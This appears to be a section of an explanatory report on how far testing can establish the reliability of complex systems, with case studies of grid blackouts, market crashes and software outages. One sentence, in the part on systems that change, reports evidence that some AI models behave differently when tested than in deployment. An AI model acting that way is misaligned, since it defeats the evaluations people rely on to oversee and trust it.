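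Faster computers have since made it practical to run huge numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct. If that program misses a certain kind of error, running more tests won't reveal it. They also reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

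### What other evidence can add

People judge a system by more than its test results. A tester may know the team that built it, or have seen similar systems run for years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics, which combine prior belief with new observations, to work out how much this knowledge can add to the test results.

They started with an observer who has no prior belief about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another t clean hours at

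t₀/(t₀+t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 91% chance of running another 100 without failure, a 50% chance of another 1,000, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must more or less believe the system will run that long before the test starts, so the test adds very little to that belief.

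A good record of earlier projects rarely justifies such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer started with no view on it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is about 92%. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes without a failure, on projects similar enough to count as the same kind of trial. Combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judge the gain to be modest.

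Unlike a test, a formal proof covers every input, including combinations nobody thought to try. Engineers describe a program and its requirements mathematically, then prove that the program has some property, such as never releasing a payment without two approvals. But the proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to the mathematical description rather than the running system. If the description assumes that the two approvals come from different people, the proof doesn't rule out one employee approving a payment twice from two accounts.

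In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recommended treating proof and careful design as evidence that a program has no faults, rather than as evidence of a particular failure rate. This is most useful for a system with a long life. If experts are justified in being 99% sure that a program is free of faults, the chance that a fault will ever make it fail is at most 1%, whether it runs for a year or a century. The 99% is hard to justify, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was keeping count of how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

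Designers can also avoid relying so heavily on one piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible. Separate safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the protection.

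### When the system changes

All of this assumes that the system stays the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the system. Unless engineers can show that a change couldn't have affected the part they tested, they have to start counting failure-free hours again from zero.

Suppose a company updates its software every week. Each version runs for 168 hours, so a week without failures supports only a claim of less than one failure per 56 hours. If the company runs the software on 1,000 servers, it collects 168,000 server-hours and can claim less than one failure per 56,000 server-hours. But that holds only for faults that affect servers one at a time. For a fault that would stop all of them at once, such as an expired certificate, the 1,000 servers together provide just one week of evidence.

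Freezing the software is also risky. Breeden warns that when a supplier releases a security fix, attackers can study it to find the weakness in systems that haven't installed it. She therefore wants firms to install fixes quickly, but recognises that a fix can itself cause disruption, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024. A firm then has to choose between a version with a known weakness and one it has barely tested.

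A test result may also fail to hold at another site that runs the same software in different surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another. This matters for connected systems because each organisation's surroundings include the other organisations' software, settings and demand.

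People also adapt to what they learn. Suppose a simulation based on last year's trading shows that a halt triggered by a 7% fall in prices stops a wave of selling. Once traders know about the halt, some may sell at 6% to get out before it takes effect, which could trigger it sooner. The simulation would then be wrong, even if it accurately described how traders behaved before they knew the rule. Breeden also cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real use. If so, even many trials without failures may reveal little about how those models will behave once deployed.

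### Are accidents inevitable?

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are tightly coupled and interactively complex, so small failures can interact in ways nobody expected or can follow at the time. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

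La Porte and Consolini (1991), among other researchers, studied organisations that seldom fail despite dangerous work, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed these good records to technical expertise, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and constant attention to small problems. In their view, the right practices can prevent the accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

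Perrow's best evidence would be an accident in a well-run system, caused by several minor failures combining in a way nobody had foreseen. The high-reliability researchers' best evidence would be a low accident rate over a very large number of operations, in a system that really is complex and tightly coupled. But either side can explain away the other's evidence. After an accident, a high-reliability researcher can say that the organisation had let its standards slip. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a past without accidents doesn't rule out a future one, so a supporter of Perrow can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet.

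Under the rule of three, thirty years without an accident at one plant supports a claim of less than one accident in ten years. That offers little reassurance if an accident could destroy a city. The evidence for air traffic control is much stronger because it covers millions of flights.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that both sides misclassified their examples. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He rated mining and manufacturing as less prone to normal accidents, although mines, refineries and chemical plants have often been dangerous. He also conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

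The high-reliability cases have a similar weakness. Leveson and colleagues say that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. If they are right, air traffic control's record doesn't show that good practices can make a tightly coupled system safe.

A fairer test would rate individual designs for coupling and complexity before anyone looked at their accident records, and then compare designs with similar hazards. Perrow said his scheme needed testing on systems he hadn't examined. Without such a test, the claim that accidents are inevitable remains unproven. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, adds that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and defines its concepts poorly.

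The weaker claim, that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, is much easier to defend, and Leveson and colleagues accept it. They reject the claim that safety measures must add complexity, because designers can remove a hazard or leave more slack between parts. Slack usually makes a system somewhat less efficient, which is one reason designers don't always provide it.

### What a passed test supports

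Suppose a bank tests its payment system. A careful report might state that on 3 March, version 4.2, with that day's settings, kept processing payments after engineers cut off the main database at the past year's peak load. The switch to the standby took 40 seconds, within the 120-second limit. When the engineers raised the load, payments began to fail at 1.6 times that peak. They found three faults and have fixed two, but haven't yet repeated the test.

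The report names the scenario, so readers can see that it doesn't cover losing both databases or the network between them. It also gives two measured margins, 80 seconds and 60% above peak load. The load margin needs some caution. The software didn't fail at the loads the engineers tried, but it could still fail below 1.6 times the peak if events arrive in an unlucky order.

The list of faults is the most certain part of the report. A single failure proves that a fault exists, but passes can't prove that none remain unless the tests cover every case. Littlewood and Strigini therefore considered stress testing software more useful for finding bugs than for measuring reliability. By that standard, the bank learned more from its three faults than from its pass, provided it fixes the last one and reruns the test.

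## Evidence from blackouts and grid disturbances

Large blackouts often come from combinations of events that nobody had listed beforehand, so investigators work backwards to find the weakness. Their findings are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each blackout: what people had tested beforehand, what the monitors showed, how long the operators had to act, and which test or measurement would have exposed the weakness.

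### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand in an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble started at 14:14, when the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The operators didn't notice, because a lack of alarms could also mean that the grid was running normally. The disturbance became uncontrollable shortly after 16:00.

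Three 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three were carrying less than their rated load, but FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. The load moved to smaller lines, which began to fail at 15:39, and to a fourth large line, which disconnected at 16:05:57. Within five minutes the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

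The Task Force used a computer model to reconstruct the state of FirstEnergy's grid at 15:05 that afternoon. It found that the grid met the N-1 rule, the standard test, because it could withstand any one of more than 800 possible losses, including the line that failed moments later. But FirstEnergy had not properly studied the loss of several components, or how prone the area around Cleveland and Akron was to unstable voltage. Nobody could have studied every combination, but a list of components that could fail for the same reason would have been much shorter. These three lines had an obvious weakness in common, since one company was responsible for cutting the trees under all of them.

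The rules gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to make the grid secure against the next one. The second line failed after 26 minutes, so even a response within the rules might have come too late. FirstEnergy did not act to secure the grid, because its staff did not understand that it was deteriorating.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability in the region, was also monitoring the grid. Its state estimator, a program that combines scattered measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, lacked live data on a line in a neighbouring utility's area. The Task Force found that this kept MISO from noticing FirstEnergy's problems earlier. MISO was also using out-of-date data to monitor flows on critical lines, so it did not notice when FirstEnergy's grid stopped meeting the N-1 rule.

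FirstEnergy had no backup for its alarms and no effective procedure for testing its monitoring tools after a repair. A test alarm every five minutes would have revealed the alarm software's failure by about 14:20, three-quarters of an hour before the first of the three lines failed.

With working alarms, the operators would have had an hour to act between that first loss and the uncontrollable cascade, though their options were shrinking. By about 15:46, they could have averted the blackout only by cutting off at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. That was 2% to 4% of the demand eventually lost in the blackout. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the investigators' view that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system near Cleveland.

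BTW Media objects that popular accounts, which often blame the alarm software, reduce a long chain of failures in planning, maintenance and coordination to a single defective program. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, and says that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose". Both are right about responsibility, but a tester still needs to know that the alarms could fail without anyone noticing.

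### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts under two chairs from unaffected operators. The panel's final report came out on 20 March 2026. Its briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the event as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

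Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment raises the voltage by supplying reactive power and lowers it by absorbing reactive power. A lightly loaded transmission line supplies reactive power.

The voltage in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 that morning. Power then began to oscillate back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators applied an agreed protocol, and the oscillations died down. But the protocol also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so the operators had disconnected some of their shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect these manually, which took time. At 12:32 only about 58%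 of the reactors' capacity was in use. The response to the oscillations had therefore left less margin against high voltage.

Spain already had little margin between its highest permitted voltage and the level at which generators disconnect. It allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. If a generator disconnects at 440 kilovolts, 10% above nominal, the margin is 5 kilovolts under the Spanish limit and 20 under the Portuguese limit.

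The power stations did little to hold the voltage down. Many wind and solar plants ran with a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced. A plant that absorbs 10 units while producing 100 absorbs only 5 when its output falls to 50, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more. Conventional power stations had to stay close to a reactive power target at least 75% of the time. The rules didn't specify how these stations should respond to fast changes and set no financial penalty for missing the target.

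At 12:32:57 a transformer serving generators near Granada disconnected. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation, and the voltage rose because those plants were no longer absorbing reactive power. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second by another 928 megawatts across five provinces. Each loss pushed up the voltage for the generators that remained. Within 24 seconds of the Granada disconnection, the peninsula had lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

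Automatic defences cut off customers to make up for the missing generation. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it can't correct excessive voltage and tends to raise it further. The panel wants operators to update these defences to deal with fast voltage changes.

The same type of defence failed for a different reason in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how an overloaded line disconnected and the area's two remaining connections then failed, leaving it an electrical island. Cutting off customers was the correct response there, but the gap between generation and demand was too large for it to work. The Czech incident was much closer to the overload models than the Spanish cascade was.

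The earliest generator trips in Spain are among the most important and worst documented steps in the sequence. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it couldn't establish why some plants disconnected because their owners had no fault recordings. Some clocks were too inaccurate to put events in order. Other events happened in parts of the grid that the operator could not fully observe, and the panel warns that its list may omit some trips. Digital Substation adds that there were too few synchronised sensors to reconstruct the oscillations completely.

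The panel could still rule out a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, which some commentators had blamed. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), says the panel's findings support neither this explanation nor the claim that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. The way renewable plants controlled their voltage did matter.

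Simulating the loss of one group of generators while the voltage was near its upper limit could have exposed the weakness. But the panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A simulation that assumed the official settings would have underestimated the risk, so engineers would first have had to check which settings the plants' owners had installed. They would also have had to compare the time staff needed to connect a reactor with the 24 seconds in which the grid collapsed.

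Digital Substation counts 21 recommendations in the 472-page report, while Particle.news' *ENTSO‑E Final Report on Iberian Blackout Issues 22 Fixes* gives 22. One recommendation would lower Spain's voltage limit to 420 kilovolts.

### Data centres that leave the grid

In July 2024, Northern Virginia suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The loss caused no blackout, but it exposed a mechanism that planners had missed. Data centres use uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) to keep their servers running through voltage dips. According to NERC, the batteries in a typical battery system take over during the dip, and the load returns to the grid soon afterwards. Another design uses a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

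Some data centres also count voltage dips. If there are three within a minute, a typical setting, the whole site moves to back-up power and stays there until someone reconnects it to the grid.

The utility's own equipment caused most of the dips. After a fault, automatic switches reconnect the line in case the fault has cleared, as it often has after a lightning strike. In July 2024 the fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another dip. The first two dips were half a second apart, and the third, which caused most of the lasting loss, came 16 seconds after the first. It would not have been the third dip within a minute if the switches had waited a full minute before the second round of attempts.

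NERC says planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for losing so much demand at once. They also needed models of how data centres respond to a fault, and NERC later urged utilities to require them. A study without the customers' settings would show a fault on this line removing only the line itself, but the actual fault also removed 1,500 megawatts of demand. The utilities had little power to demand the settings because NERC's standards did not cover data centres. PJM reports that this was still true in August 2026.

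Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, compares the data centres to wind and solar plants, whose equipment had also disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. If planners had asked then which other equipment might disconnect in the same way, they could have found the problem before the data centres grew so large.

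The larger event of July 2026 began with badly tightened bolts, which probably overheated a connector until part of a conductor pulled free. In the preliminary timeline that Wharton presented with Dominion, the line first opened at 7:56:09. After several attempts to reconnect it, 2,970 megawatts of demand left the grid at 7:56:33. This loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave 67 seconds later.

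This feedback resembles the one in Spain, where each disconnection also raised the voltage for whatever remained connected, but the feedback in Virginia stopped much sooner. Some capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, disconnected automatically when the voltage rose too high, and operators made further corrections. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. Automatic switching was an important difference from Spain, where staff had to connect the reactors by hand, though the grids differed in many other ways.

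Estimates of the event's size vary. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but Dominion's demand fell by 3,869 from one minute to the next, and PJM's by 3,779. Henry's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss at roughly 3,000. For the February 2025 event, PJM gives about 1,500 megawatts, while Energy Connects reports that NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800. These differences don't change the explanation, but they matter to planners deciding how large a loss the grid must survive.

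### The cases compared

| Question | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Northern Virginia, 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had people tested or prepared for? | Single losses, with too little study of several together | Oscillations and shortages of power, but not fast rises in voltage | Sudden losses of generation, but not of demand |
| What did the monitors show? | No alarms at FirstEnergy; an incomplete picture at MISO | Voltage within the operating range after the oscillations; some generators out of view | The faults and the fall in demand, but not the customers' settings |
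| How long was there to act? | 60 minutes from the first of the three line losses to the uncontrollable cascade | 24 seconds from the Granada trip to separation from France and Morocco | 16 seconds from the first dip to the third in 2024; 24 seconds from the line opening to the first large loss in 2026 |
| What would have exposed the weakness? | Regular test alarms, tree inspections, and simulated losses of several lines near Cleveland | Simulated generator trips at high voltage, with the plants' actual settings | Simulated repeated dips, with the customers' actual settings |

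Better alarms could have helped in Ohio because operators there had time to act on them. In Spain and Virginia, the final sequence was too fast for a person to understand and respond, so protection had to come from settings and automatic equipment chosen beforehand.

### Hindsight and selection

Investigators are good at working out how a disturbance happened. They can show that data centres were counting voltage dips, or that a control room had no working alarms, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that such a failure is possible. Their conclusions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently are less reliable, because they come from a model or from judgement.

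People who review a blackout already know how it ended, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. *Overseers Missed Big Picture as Failures Led to Blackout* (Lipton, Perez-Pena and Wald, 2003) describes a telephone call between two grid overseers 22 minutes before the 2003 blackout. They discussed the loss of a major line in Ohio, which they found troubling but still routine. A reader who knows what came next will see a missed warning, but to judge the callers fairly, one would need to know how many similar calls had been made without anything going wrong afterwards.

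Suppose a similar warning pattern appears on 50 days in ten years, and a blackout follows on one of them. Investigators of the blackout will find the warning, but it was a false alarm on the other 49 days. Suppose also that cutting off 1,500 megawatts for an hour always prevents the blackout. If operators do so on all 50 days, customers lose 75,000 megawatt-hours, compared with 618,000 in a blackout of 61,800 megawatts that lasts ten hours. Acting on every warning is therefore worthwhile, even though 49 of the 50 cuts are unnecessary. If the pattern appears more than 412 times for each blackout, customers lose more electricity from the cuts than from the blackout. Investigators can't tell from the blackout alone whether the pattern appears that often.

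The cases that reach investigators are also subject to selection bias, because ENTSO-E's rules require an expert panel only for the more serious classes of incident. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reprints the panel's classification of the Iberian blackout, records that the oscillations before the blackout met none of the criteria for an incident. The voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the high-voltage criterion requires more than 30 seconds. If the oscillations had died away without a blackout, they would not have led to a panel.

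Selection also makes it hard to tell causes from ordinary conditions. Spain's reactors needed manual switching on the day of the blackout, but they presumably needed it on many uneventful days too. The mechanism gives good reason to think manual switching made the blackout more likely. Estimating by how much would require records from days when the voltage was equally high and the grid survived.

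Some records of that kind exist. The outage logs that Dobson and Carreras analysed included thousands of small cascades that ended harmlessly, and NERC's review of the 2024 event covers a disturbance that caused no blackout. According to The Vanguard USA's *Dominion puts Virginia grid utilization at 41% in filing* (2026), Dominion counted 172 warnings in its area in 2026 that ordinary corrective action might not be enough if a component failed, up from eight in 2023. These warnings give some idea of how often a stressed grid operates without failing. But they cover only the dangers that operators know how to calculate, and in July 2024 the grid's operators did not know that the data centres were counting voltage disturbances.

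## Evidence from market crashes and online service outages

Stock exchanges and software companies keep better records than the Spanish power stations whose missing fault recordings hampered the blackout panel. Exchanges timestamp every order, often to a thousandth of a second, and software engineers can usually rerun a faulty program to see what it does. But researchers still disagree about what caused the 2010 flash crash, one of the best-recorded failures.

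### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures, traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

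At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to the regulators' description, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program that carried out the sale was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

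This rule is flawed because volume can rise without anyone being willing to hold more contracts. If two traders pass the same 100 contracts back and forth ten times, the volume is 1,000 and the program can sell another 90, even though they still hold only 100 contracts between them.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, engaged in what regulators called "hot potato" trading. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

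Kirilenko and colleagues used CFTC records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which made up about 34% of volume in the three days before the crash. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The market's safety margin was the number of contracts traders were willing to hold, which the volume figures didn't measure.

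Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but the exchange didn't execute any. It reopened trading with an auction, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to recover.

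The pause didn't apply to individual shares. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, had spread the disruption to other venues within minutes, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). Many automated systems in the stock market had stopped trading because the sudden fall exceeded limits set by their owners. These limits protected individual firms but together removed many of the buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Shares in Accenture, which had traded at about $40, briefly sold for one cent.

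### Disagreement about the cause

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubted that he had caused it. They found that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the E-mini order book in the hour before the crash, as the allegation would suggest. But orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices on the days they studied. They concluded that Waddell & Reed's sale, in an already nervous market, was enough to explain the fall.

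They also said they couldn't rule out an indirect effect, because some trading programs may have been looking for such orders. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea doesn't settle whether the crash would have happened without him.

The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that trades in the main exchange-traded fund on the S&P 500 were publicly reported with growing delays during the crash, so some traders may have been relying on old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. The five-second pause had occurred shortly before, so it is hard to tell from timing which of the two explains the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

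In their 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders' responses had made the fall worse. In their 2014 version, they concluded that these traders had contributed to the crash without causing it. Their main finding in the later version that supplied the figures above is that the traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices fell. These conclusions differ in emphasis but are compatible, because a trader who always sells quickly when prices drop can do more damage on a day when few others are buying.

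Aldrich and colleagues could also compare the crash with a similar day that had no crash, which is hard to do for a blackout. On 9 August 2011 the exchange handled a record number of messages while the market was again under stress. Between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m. the E-mini followed much the same path as on the day of the crash, except for the sudden fall and recovery. Message traffic peaked higher in 2011, so an alarm based on it could have gone off that day even though there was no crash.

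This comparison helps rule out a poor warning signal, but it doesn't identify the cause of the crash. Analysts don't have the trading programs that were running on 6 May 2010, so they can't simulate that afternoon without Waddell & Reed's orders or without Sarao's.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its servers was running old code. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

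Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it could no longer stop sending orders.

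In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that reused a flag (a marker on an order) previously used to switch on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time, over several days from 27 July. Gradual release is normally a good way to find a fault before it affects many machines, but it didn't help here, presumably because no live orders carried the flag until the exchange's programme began on 1 August.

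When the orders arrived, seven of Knight's servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

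Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some orders for early trading also carried the flag, and from about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error called "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. The SEC considers that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the loss. That is easier to say in hindsight, and the SEC doesn't say how many similar emails staff received on ordinary days.

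Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have given a clearer warning, but Knight had no control that did this. The server was producing an average of about 1,500 trades a second, so such a check should have revealed the mismatch almost at once.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up when the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no alerts, ran behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders from going out. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the problem while the router kept sending orders.

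They then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Rolling back a bad update is a common response, but the incoming orders still carried the flag, which switched on Power Peg on those servers once the new code was gone.

Knight had reviewed its safeguards the year before and concluded that they met the SEC's rule. The reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the review couldn't identify controls that Knight lacked.

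An earlier accident could also have prompted a broader review. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

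CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file with new instructions for detecting attacks, and about 8.5 million computers around the world crashed, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between two programs. The Content Validator checked files before release on the assumption that the software would have 21 values to compare with the instructions. The Content Interpreter, which applied the instructions on customers' computers, received only 20. The new file required a check of the 21st value, so the Interpreter read past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

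Earlier tests had missed this because they used a wildcard for the 21st value. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter didn't need to read the missing value. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* quotes the company as saying that the first several files sent to customers had used wildcards too. Those files all worked, but they provided no evidence about this fault, because the rule of three counts only trials in which the fault could have appeared.

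CrowdStrike had nonetheless relied on those successes. In the preliminary review that TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes, the company says it released the file because of tests in March, trust in the validator's checks and the earlier releases. All three had the same gap, since none covered a real value in the 21st field. A single trial that ran such a value through both the validator and the interpreter would have crashed a test machine.

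The file reached so many computers at once because CrowdStrike sent instruction files like this one to all customers quickly, to protect them from new attacks. The company released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but those who did were still sent instruction files as quickly as everyone else.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the Windows computers running the software were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

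CrowdStrike now sends each file through a series of "deployment rings", groups of computers that receive it one after another, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub*. If the first ring had contained 1% of the 8.5 million computers and the release had stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed. The next ring has to wait until the first reports that it is healthy, because a crashed computer may not be able to report an error. Anyone who takes a lack of error reports as a sign of success could make the same mistake as the Ohio operators whose alarms had stopped working in 2003.

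A fault that crashes one computer in a million would probably not show up in a ring of 85,000, but this matters little because it would crash only eight or nine of the full 8.5 million. Staged release is much weaker against faults triggered by a particular date or event, such as the flag at Knight, because every ring can run normally until the trigger occurs. It also delays the new protection for customers in the last ring, which makes it a difficult choice when an attack is already under way.

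### Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025

The AWS outage that stopped payments at British banks in October 2025 began with a fault in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases. Amazon explained the fault in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025). Amazon constantly adds and removes machines, so it uses automated systems to keep the database's DNS addresses up to date.

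One of these systems, the Planner, produces lists of addresses called plans. Another, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect. Amazon runs three Enactors in separate locations so the work can continue if one fails.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow. When it started, it correctly found that its plan was newer than the one in use. While it was still working, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began a routine clean-up of old ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new plan with its own, and the clean-up deleted the older plan because of its age. This left DynamoDB's regional address record empty and the automation unable to correct it, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

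Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which separate processes finish. Testing one Enactor alone wouldn't have revealed it. A tester would have had to delay one Enactor long enough for another to install a newer plan and start the clean-up. The extra Enactors protected Amazon against the loss of any one of them but also made this failure possible.

The DNS record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. By Amazon's account, its engineers had identified DNS as the source of the outage by 12:38 a.m., but the company didn't publicly announce a potential root cause until 2:01, so the search was shorter than the public notices suggest. The engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25, but EC2, the service through which customers rent computers, didn't fully recover until 1:50 p.m.

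EC2 depends on a management system that keeps a "lease" on each physical server and must regularly renew it using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases began to expire. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on servers without a lease.

When the database returned, the management system tried to renew the leases across all its servers. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out, and the system queued more work to retry them. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the management system, and by 5:28 the system had recovered the leases.

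EC2 could now start new machines, but it had a backlog of network settings to send them. Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic, began checking some of these machines before their network connections were ready. The machines failed one check and passed the next, so the load balancers repeatedly removed and restored them. The extra work slowed the health checks, which led the load balancers to remove working capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off some of the automatic removals to bring that capacity back.

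### Overload that outlives its trigger

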